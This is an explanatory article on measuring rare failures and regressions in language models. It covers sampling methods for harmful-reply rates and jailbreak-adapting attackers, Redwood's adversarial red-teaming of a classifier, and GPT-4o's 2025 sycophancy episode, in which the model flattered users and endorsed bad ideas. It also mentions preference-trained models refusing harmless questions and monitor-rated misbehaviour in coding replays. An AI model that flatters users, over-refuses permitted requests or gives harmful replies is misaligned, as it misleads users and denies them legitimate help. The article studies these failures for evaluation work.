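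An adversary that causes more crashes doesn't necessarily give a better estimate. In one version of the training, the background cars learned only from traffic they were generating themselves. They caused more and more crashes, but the weighted crash rate was too low. The cars may have concentrated on some kinds of crash and neglected others.

Both studies describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that the estimates match the simulated natural traffic on average. They match real roads only as well as the simulation does. The 2021 study's driving data came from dry highways in daylight, and the 2023 study didn't model weather, so neither estimate includes crashes that happen only in snow.

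### Why language models are harder

The driving researchers could calculate every weight because they knew the probability of each manoeuvre in both kinds of traffic. They also had to change only a few choices, since most accidents involve few vehicles. In 2018, crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal injuries in US traffic.

Nobody has a comparable model of what people type into a chatbot. A developer can estimate what share of messages concern medicine, but not the probability that someone will send a particular 300-word message next month. The developer can therefore weight broad groups of conversations but still has to sample randomly within each group.

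Researchers know the probabilities of a language model's replies because the model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. They can therefore use importance sampling to estimate how often the model will give a harmful reply to a single prompt.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed why this is useful. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered only 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

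To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activity to make it more willing to help with harmful requests. They sampled replies from this unsafe version and weighted each one. For example, if the unsafe version would write a certain harmful reply one time in ten and the original one time in 10,000, that reply gets a weight of 1/1,000. They could also mix in some of the original model's probabilities, so that any reply the original could give remained possible. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

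In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by retraining the model to produce them more often. In the setting where they could best check the results, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. The errors were still large, since with 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small early language model, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Checking the method takes so much sampling that the researchers used only small models.

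Long replies make the weights unstable, because the weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% on each token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 200-token reply differs from 1 by a factor of about 17,000. The unsafe version may also learn one easy way to fail and rarely produce the others. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid training an unsafe version. They sample from the original model and spend more of the budget on continuing partial replies that seem likely to end in a failure.

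These methods estimate *p*(*x*), the chance of failure on a given prompt, but not how often people send that prompt. Even a precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to a similar one, because Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated failure rates across many inputs, using small models and a mathematically specified distribution of inputs. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the models' internal activity, and both were better than random sampling. But a developer can't mathematically specify the distribution of users' messages.

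### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, proposed a method that needs no weights. The method aims to predict a model's worst failure across a large number of queries by testing it on a much smaller sample of the same kind.

A single reply to each query would show only whether it failed that time. They instead estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be informative even if no failure has occurred yet. Let *T*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Their forecast assumes that, for large *n*,

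log(−log *T*(*n*)) = *a* − *b* log *n*.

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten most failure-prone queries in the sample, then extend the line to larger numbers.

Suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. With ten times as many queries, the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line holds, it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. The worst query in 10,000 should fail about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

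In the main experiment, the researchers used a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical or biological substances. They forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 such requests would elicit a specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Their method fitted a curve to only the ten sampled requests most likely to elicit the harmful answer, and it underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

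The average error was still a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, though, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies instead of calculating the probability of a specific answer, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

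The forecasts can vary a lot with the sample because they depend on only ten queries. The researchers tested the forecasts on at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled, while popular chatbots receive billions. They think the method would extend to that scale, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

The method also assumes that the sampled queries come from the same distribution as future ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adjust their requests to the model's replies. They note that searching directly for failures can find some that are too rare ever to occur in use and miss others that will occur.

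### Attackers who change their behaviour

Weighting fails for human attackers because an evaluator doesn't know how likely they are to try a particular attack. A red team might find a 2,000-word jailbreak that always works. To weight it, the evaluator would have to know how many people will discover it, copy it or invent something similar.

Even perfect data about past attacks wouldn't solve this, because attackers adapt to the system. Suppose 90% of attackers use attack A, which works half the time, and 10% use attack B, which works 40% of the time. Overall, 49% of attempts succeed. If the developer blocks attack A completely, the success rate calculated with the old weights is 4%. But if everyone switches to attack B, the actual rate will be 40%.

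The driving studies, by contrast, used an adversary only to reach rare situations faster. They were estimating crashes caused by ordinary drivers, who aren't looking for a particular car's weaknesses. If people learned that self-driving cars always brake and began deliberately cutting in front of them, the probabilities from old traffic data would no longer apply.

### Measuring ordinary failures and attackers' effort separately

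*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported both an ordinary failure rate and a measure of resistance to attack for the same system. In this early experiment at Redwood Research, the researchers had a language model continue stories and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They then paid people to find injuries that the classifier missed and retrained it on those examples. Some of these people had a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

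| Measurement | Original classifier | After training on all the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary continuations | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a missed injury without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a missed injury with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The training made the classifier about twice as hard to fool, but the test on ordinary continuations showed no improvement. That test could easily have failed to detect a halving of the failure rate, because two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Ziegler and colleagues, who had people label 100,033 continuations, acknowledge that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such reliable classifiers.

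The time needed to find a failure depends on the attackers as well as the classifier. The paid attackers tended to find borderline injuries, while the researchers used the same tool to find more blatant ones. An evaluator can compare 13 minutes with 26 if the attackers are similar, but can't convert either figure into a failure rate for ordinary stories by weighting it.

### Using both kinds of test to improve a system

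A developer who only wants to remove failures can combine the two kinds of test without knowing any weights. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo proposed this for ordinary software because it is hard to make a program extremely reliable with operational testing alone (*Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, 2013). Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues later chose new tests using both the operational profile and information about which parts of the code the tests exercise (*Adaptive Coverage and Operational Profile-based Testing for Reliability Improvement*, 2017).

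The two-fault program from the theory section shows how large the benefit can be. Fault A is common, while fault B is rare but easy for the debug team to find.

| 1,000 tests | Expected failure rate after repair |
|---|---|
| All debug | 0.37% |
| All operational | 0.009% |
| 900 operational and 100 debug | 0.0001% |

The operational tests almost certainly find A, and the debug tests almost certainly find B. The mixture does so well here because the debug team happens to be good at finding B, the fault that operational tests miss. If the team were no better than operational testing at finding B, replacing 100 operational tests with debug tests would not help.

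## Comparing two model versions on the same test cases

After repairing or retraining a model, a developer has to decide whether to release the new version. The new version may have a higher average score but fail at things users relied on. A regression is a behaviour on which the new version does worse than the old one. To find regressions, engineers run both versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case.

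### Positive and negative flips

A positive flip is a case the old version got wrong and the new version gets right. A negative flip is the reverse. If the old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 810, there are 10 more positive flips than negative flips.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 140 |

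The net gain of 10 answers comes from 60 positive flips and 50 negative ones. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip from right to wrong, which is 5% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the number of cases the old version got right, so their rate would be 50 out of 800, or 6.25%. The second rate is closer to what users notice, because it is the chance that a case the old version got right now fails.

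The two rates differ widely when the old version is often wrong, and papers can be unclear about which one they report. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested language models that judge how relevant a passage is to a search query, and counted a judgement as correct if it matched a person's. They write that replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the old model's correct judgements. But the old model was right 56% to 60% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct judgements would lower accuracy by at most 17 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 20 to 22. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all judgements, which means the update lost nearly half of the correct ones.

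### Testing whether a gain is real

In the example, the new version might be better, or it might have been lucky with these questions. The 890 questions on which both versions were right or both were wrong don't help to settle this. If the versions were equally good, each of the 110 flips would be as likely to be positive as negative, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the flips depart from an even split. With *b* negative flips and *c* positive ones, the test statistic is

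(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 10² / 110 ≈ 0.91.

Two equally good versions would produce a value at least this large about 34% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.34), so the gain is not statistically significant. The exact coin-toss calculation gives 39%.

The same net gain of 10 answers can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many flips there are.

| Positive flips | Negative flips | *p* from McNemar's test | Formerly right answers lost |
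|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.07 | 1.25% |
| 60 | 50 | 0.34 | 6.25% |
| 160 | 150 | 0.57 | 18.75% |

Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive. An evaluator who treated 80% and 81% as scores from two separate sets of questions would calculate a standard error of 1.8 percentage points for the difference, instead of 1.05.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of the exact test to check whether a more efficient way of running a model makes it less accurate. In one case, storing some of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's intermediate results at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions. Under a rule of thumb from earlier research, any drop of up to two points is negligible, but the test gave a *p*-value of about 0.00002 for this one.

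Counting flips alone would not have revealed this problem. The lower-precision setting flipped 9.0% of the scores. Another compressed version of the same model flipped 8.7%, but its flips were evenly balanced and its accuracy did not fall.

An update can be harmful even when its positive and negative flips balance, since McNemar's test concerns only the net change. If all 50 negative flips in the worked example were on questions about drug doses, a hospital would have good reason to keep the old version, whatever the *p*-value for the whole test set.

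### Flips without an update

Some flips are not caused by the update, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a version answers a question correctly with probability *p*, two runs of that version produce a negative flip with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose the old version in the example always answers 710 questions correctly, gets 180 right half the time and always fails the other 110. Its expected score is 800. Running it twice would produce about 45 negative and 45 positive flips, so 50 negative flips after an update would not be unusual. If two runs of the old version produced only 5 negative flips, the update would almost certainly have caused most of the 50.

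The developer therefore needs to compare two runs of the old version with each other, as well as comparing the old version with the new one, even at temperature zero. Kübler and colleagues repeated exactly the same test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperature zero, and 1.31% of the scores flipped, though overall accuracy changed by only 0.02 points. Changing the hardware or the software that runs the model flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of the scores. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, which is sometimes enough to change a word in the model's output.

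Yu and colleagues ran their Gemini judges three times and found that overall agreement with people varied by less than 0.1 points. Individual judgements could still have flipped between runs, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Comparing individual judgements across the three runs would have shown how many of the flips between versions were noise.

Retraining adds more randomness. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) retrained the language model BERT with a different random seed, and an average of 4.3% of answers across seven language tasks flipped from right to wrong. Moving to a larger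 BERT model flipped 4.6%, so most of those flips could have come from retraining alone.

Repeated runs can distinguish changes between model versions from chance variation in a single run. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran two versions of Llama and two of Qwen ten times each on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but by Cacioli's measure it reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably deteriorated on 10.3%. Deteriorations outnumbered improvements on physics questions for Llama and on law questions for Qwen.

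Cacioli also compared single runs of the two Llama versions at temperature zero. Of the 329 questions that flipped, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single-run comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that had reliably changed.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because Cacioli counted a change of only two correct answers in ten as reliable. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two correct answers about 50% of the time. But most of the reliable changes were larger. For Llama, 71% were changes of four or more answers in ten, which would happen by chance on such a question only about 12% of the time.

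### How many cases a comparison needs

Kaur writes that a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. Suppose a developer wants to confirm that a failure rate has fallen from *p*₁ to *p*₂, using separate prompts for each version. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of prompts per version is about

6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

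| Fall in the failure rate | Prompts per version | Expected failures, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 340 | 34 and 17 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,700 | 37 and 18 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 37,000 | 37 and 19 |

A two-sided test, which looks for changes in either direction, would need about 4,700 prompts instead of 3,700. With only 1,000 prompts per version, a one-sided test would miss a real fall from 1% to 0.5% almost two thirds of the time, so a developer would learn very little from finding no significant difference.

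Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a difference if the versions tend to fail on the same ones, but barely reduces it if their failures are unrelated. For example, if the old version fails on 1% of prompts and the new version fixes half of those failures without adding any, about 1,350 shared prompts are enough to detect the drop to 0.5%.

To detect a change of *δ* in accuracy, a paired test needs about 6.2*f*/*δ*² questions, where *f* is the share of questions that flip. Detecting a one-point drop takes about 6,800 questions if 11% flip, as in the worked example, but only about 1,200 if 2% flip. A developer therefore needs to estimate how often the versions will disagree before choosing the size of a test.

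Running each question several times also helps. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. With *N* questions and *K* runs per question, the variance of the difference between two models is roughly

(data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *N*.

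Averaging over more runs reduces only the prediction noise, but Wang found that this was usually most of the total noise when comparing models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

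Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions that are unlikely to flip, since only flips affect the result of McNemar's test. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times on about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions and dropped those it always or never got right. This removed almost half the questions but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions produced.

The shortcut makes sense for compression, which changes a model only slightly. It is riskier for a newly trained version because the trimmed test, like Bowman and Dahl's filtered test without negation, can't show whether the new version has lost an ability the old one had mastered.

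### Testing many categories

Developers usually test for several kinds of failure at once. If a developer tests nine categories at the 5% level and the new version is no worse in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, provided the tests are independent. With 20 categories, it is 64%. The chance is lower if results in different categories tend to rise and fall together.

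The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of categories, so each of the nine tests uses about 0.56%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real regressions harder to detect. Detecting a change from 0.5% to 1% would take about 6,800 prompts per version in each category instead of 3,700.

A developer who worries more about missing a regression could keep the 5% threshold and retest every flagged category on new prompts. The chance that any of the nine categories is falsely flagged in both rounds is about 2%. The retest needs new prompts because a category flagged through bad luck with one set of prompts would often be flagged again with the same set.

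Combining the categories into one test avoids the problem but can hide a regression that affects only one category. Kübler and colleagues propose running three combined tests. One pools all the flips, another uses the largest drop on any benchmark, and the last, Fisher's method, combines the separate *p*-values. For a version of Llama with its weights stored at 8 bits, the pooled test was not significant (*p* = 0.21), while the other two gave *p*-values of about 0.013. Raising an alarm when any of the three *p*-values is below 0.05 could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, though the rate was lower in their simulations.

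### Test sets built from old failures

Many teams save the prompts that a model has failed and run them again on each new version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of core tasks and previously observed failures whenever the model, its instructions or its documents change. Such a set is useful for checking whether a known failure has come back, but it is a misleading measure of whether the new version fails less often overall.

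Suppose a developer runs the old version once on 10,000 prompts drawn from real traffic. If run repeatedly, it would always fail on 100 of them, fail half the time on another 500, and never fail on the rest. The single run produces about 350 failures, or 3.5%, and the developer saves the prompts that the old version failed on as a challenge set.

| Version tested | Failures on the 350 saved prompts | Failures on all 10,000 prompts |
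|---|---|---|
| Old version, original run | 350 | 350 |
| Old version, run again | 225 | 350 |
| New version with the same failure rate on unrelated prompts | 12 | 350 |

When the developer runs the unchanged model again, it fails on all 100 of the hopeless prompts but on only about 125 of the 250 that it had failed by bad luck. Its failure rate on the set drops from 100% to about 64%, so it seems to have improved by more than a third. This effect is called regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one the next time.

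The new version fails on about 3.5% of any set of prompts chosen without regard to its weaknesses, so it fails on about 12 of the 350 saved prompts. Failures seem to have fallen by 97%, although users will encounter as many as before. About 338 of the new version's 350 failures on the original traffic are on prompts that the developer didn't save.

In general, let *pᵢ* be the old version's chance of failing on prompt *i* and *qᵢ* the new version's. The expected failure rate of the new version on the saved prompts is approximately

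Σ *pᵢqᵢ* / Σ *pᵢ*.

This is an average of *qᵢ* that gives the most weight to the prompts that the old version failed most often. For an unchanged model, *qᵢ* equals *pᵢ*, and the result is below 100% unless the model either always fails or never fails on each individual prompt. If *qᵢ* is unrelated to *pᵢ*, the result is the new version's average failure rate.

Cacioli's results show a similar pattern in real models. Llama 3.1 reliably improved on 163 of the questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at most two times in ten, and got worse on none, leaving out questions that were hopeless for both versions. Among questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least eight times in ten, Llama 3.1 got worse on 105 and improved on none. Some of this was inevitable, because a model that nearly always fails a question has little room to get worse on it. A challenge set made from Llama 3's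 failures would still have suggested far more progress than the actual 1.6 points.

Rerunning the old version on the saved prompts gives a fairer baseline of 225 failures instead of 350. Saving only prompts that fail several times in a row also reduces the effect of luck. But neither step removes the bias that worried Bowman and Dahl, because the set still leaves out the new version's weaknesses.

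The best solution is to run both versions on all 10,000 prompts. There would then be roughly 338 positive and 338 negative flips, and McNemar's test would find no difference. If that is too expensive, a fresh random sample is at least fair to both versions. Challenge sets also tend to accumulate cases with wrong answer keys.

### Updating the grader

Changing the grader can create an apparent regression even if the tested model hasn't changed. In the study by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini agreed with human judges on 55.8% of passages from one dataset, while GPT-5 Mini, using the same instructions, agreed on only 35.6%. With different instructions, which split the judgement into a series of questions, agreement rose from 39.0% with GPT-4o Mini to 45.1% with GPT-5 Mini. A newer model can therefore be a better or worse grader depending on its instructions, which may have been written for the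 older model.

A developer who has changed graders since the last release therefore needs to have the new grader label the old version's replies too, instead of relying on the old version's published score.

### Training models to flip less

Research on reducing negative flips began with image classifiers. Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one mainly on examples that the old one got right. They point out that copying the old model would eliminate negative flips but also any improvement. In a test with two models of the same design, their method cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Combining the predictions of many separately trained models cut the negative flip rate to 1.7%, but needed about 16 times as many parameters.

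Xie and colleagues applied both ideas to language tasks and found that negative flips often far outnumbered the net gain in correct answers. On one task, moving to the larger BERT model improved accuracy by 0.35 points, but 2.8% of answers went from right to wrong. In this upgrade, imitating the old model reduced negative flips by 36% on average, and combining several models reduced them by 21%. When only the random seed changed, combining models worked better, reducing negative flips by 56% compared with 31% for imitation. This may be because combining models mostly removes randomness introduced by training, while imitation also preserves what the old model did well.

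*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a company builds on someone else's language model and that model is updated. The company often trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for its own task. When the underlying model changes from, say, Llama 1 to Llama 2, the company has to retrain the adapter, and some answers that used to be right become wrong. These are called negative flips. The researchers reduced them by up to 40% by training the adapter to follow the old model on words the adapter was predicting incorrectly and the new model on the others.

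They also argue that evaluators should count changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake and a new one can surprise them. For tasks such as summarising, where answers aren't simply right or wrong, they count a negative flip when the new model's summary scores lower than the old model's.

Training a model to give answers people prefer can make it refuse harmless questions that it used to answer well, such as what the toughest questions in the world are. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour only on examples where this training has made it worse. On one dataset, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this reduced the negative flip rate from 39.9% to 31.9%. A negative flip here means that the judge preferred the old answer, so these rates aren't comparable with the rate at which correct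 answers become wrong.

### Predicting which answers will flip

If a developer could tell which answers were likely to be negative flips, it could send those requests to the old version or to a person. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested possible warning signs of negative flips on five updates to small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They used six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, maths and programming. Some signs came from one version alone, such as its confidence in its answer. Others measured how far the two versions disagreed, for example about the probability of each word in an answer.

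No single warning sign worked best on every type of task. For multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence was the best warning sign, and comparing the versions added little. For programming and harder maths, measures of disagreement between the versions often improved the predictions, but not for every update. Combining several of these measures rarely did better than using the best one alone.

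The predictions also got worse under realistic conditions. Sheng and Lu measured the chance that a randomly chosen negative flip would get a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other case, so 50% is no better than guessing. When the new version's confidence was used to predict negative flips on MMLU-Pro, this chance was 82% to 85% among questions the old version had answered correctly. But a developer usually doesn't know which answers were correct, and on all questions it was only 59% to 63%. Low confidence probably indicates a difficult question, which the old version may also have got wrong.

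Sheng and Lu ran each version once per question, so numerical noise may have caused some of the flips. Those flips may have been impossible to predict, which would also limit how well any warning sign can work.

Sheng and Lu tested sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. They highlighted three combinations of update and benchmark, and only one showed a clear net gain. When Gemma 1.1 was updated to Gemma 2, this method fixed 5 of the 17 negative flips on HumanEval but lost 2 answers that the new version had got right, for a net gain of 3 problems out of 164. The researchers had also chosen the warning sign used to identify risky requests after seeing the results.

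## Regressions reported in released models

When a new version scores lower than the old one, the developer has to find out why, because a faulty grader, a misconfigured server and a damaged model need different fixes. In several published cases, the first explanation was wrong. In others, the scores had not fallen, and users noticed the problem before the developer did.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

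In July 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the default guess had changed.

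Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. On the balanced test, the March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. If the results on the primes stayed the same, the March version got about 70% of the composites right, much better than Narayanan and Kapoor had found. Part of the decline therefore remained after the correction. Chen and colleagues attributed some of it to the June version following the instruction to think step by step less often. This is again a change in behavior, and a model that skips the working may still be able to do it if prompted differently.

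The same paper reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test ran each reply without removing them. Once the researchers stripped out the extra text, the June version did better than the March one.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a given prompt. They thought a change in behaviour could still do harm, because this one would have broken a company's software if it pasted GPT-4's code straight into a program. OpenAI gave such customers more time by extending access to the March version until at least June 2024.

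### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes the evidence the company had before releasing a model update. Offline tests looked good, and the small share of users given the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and did not call it sycophantic. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called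 this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a representative test, since ordinary users asked whatever they wanted, but it was graded by their approval. Approval is a poor measure of sycophancy because people often like flattery, and a larger trial would only have measured approval more precisely. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so the trial was likely to reward much the same thing as the training and couldn't serve as an independent check.

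OpenAI believes the problem was caused by a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The new signal had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Afterwards OpenAI said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good, give more weight to testers' impressions, and add sycophancy tests. Three months later, the GPT-5 card reported results from two such tests.

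A tester's unease is weak evidence, and a developer that halted a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But following up would have taken little effort. Running both versions on a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes something foolish would probably have shown whether the testers were right.

### Faults outside the model

A model can also get worse for users without being retrained. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced a month of complaints about Claude to three overlapping faults in the systems that run it.

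| Fault | Began | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse replies from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug corrupted the step that shortlists likely next tokens | Late August | Worse replies from Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly other models |

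The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. Some people therefore saw a persistent decline while others saw nothing unusual.

Anthropic's benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Even without that recovery, a rough calculation shows that the routing fault would have been hard to detect when it affected few requests. Suppose that half of misrouted requests get a wrong answer instead of a correct one, and that 2.5% of answers flip between any two runs for unrelated reasons. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, accuracy falls by 0.4 points, and a paired test needs about 11,000 questions to detect the drop.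 If 16% are misrouted, accuracy falls by eight points and about 100 questions are enough. Both figures assume that test questions are routed in the same way as users' requests. A test run only on correctly configured servers can't detect the fault, however many questions it includes.

Anthropic corrected the routing, undid the faulty configuration and replaced the shortlisting method with an exact one. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems. Its privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, which slowed the investigation because the engineers often had no failing example to study.

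Seven months later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), a similar account for its coding agent. This time it traced the complaints to three deliberate changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some replies took too long. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and it judged this a good trade-off. Users gave the regression more weight than Anthropic had, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.

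On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the software keep deleting it on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests. A benchmark that starts each task in a new session and runs it without a long pause would not trigger this bug, even if its tasks were very difficult.

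On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests while removing lines from the instructions one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes these instructions, and to have more staff use the exact version customers get.

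### Four findings about GPT-5.5

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports several score declines that justify different actions, although they look alike in a table. The hate score on the challenge set fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 0.868 for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI traced the drop to translation requests that its policy allows.

This finding justifies correcting the grader and rescoring both models. It wouldn't justify retraining the model, which could teach it to refuse translations it is supposed to provide. Rescoring GPT-5.4 matters because the same grader produced its 0.943. GPT-5.4 may have refused more of the translations, leaving the grader less to flag. In that case, the model with the lower score would be following the policy better.

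The extremism score also fell 7.5 points, from 1.000 to 0.925, but OpenAI gives no such explanation for this drop. OpenAI reports in the card that most of the regressions on the challenge set are not statistically significant, but does not identify which ones are. GPT-5.4 had no failures on extremism, so every case whose result changed went from pass to fail, and the strength of the evidence depends on the number of these cases. The table gives the *p*-value of a two-sided coin-toss test for three hypothetical test-set sizes, assuming one reply per case.

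| Extremism cases | New failures | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 15 | 0.00006 |

Even the smallest set would be somewhat concerning, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had also scored 1.000. If all four models were equally reliable, the chance that three failures would all come from the newest is (1/4)³, or about 1.6%. Picking out extremism after seeing results for nine categories weakens that argument. The finding justifies reading the failed replies and testing both models on new extremism cases, but it is not enough to conclude that GPT-5.5 is more willing to help extremists.

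OpenAI also replayed its internal coding sessions with both models. The original sessions used GPT-5.4 and an earlier version of GPT-5.5, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour in the last turn of each replay from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, but nearly always at low severity. Severity 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and severity 4 never occurred.

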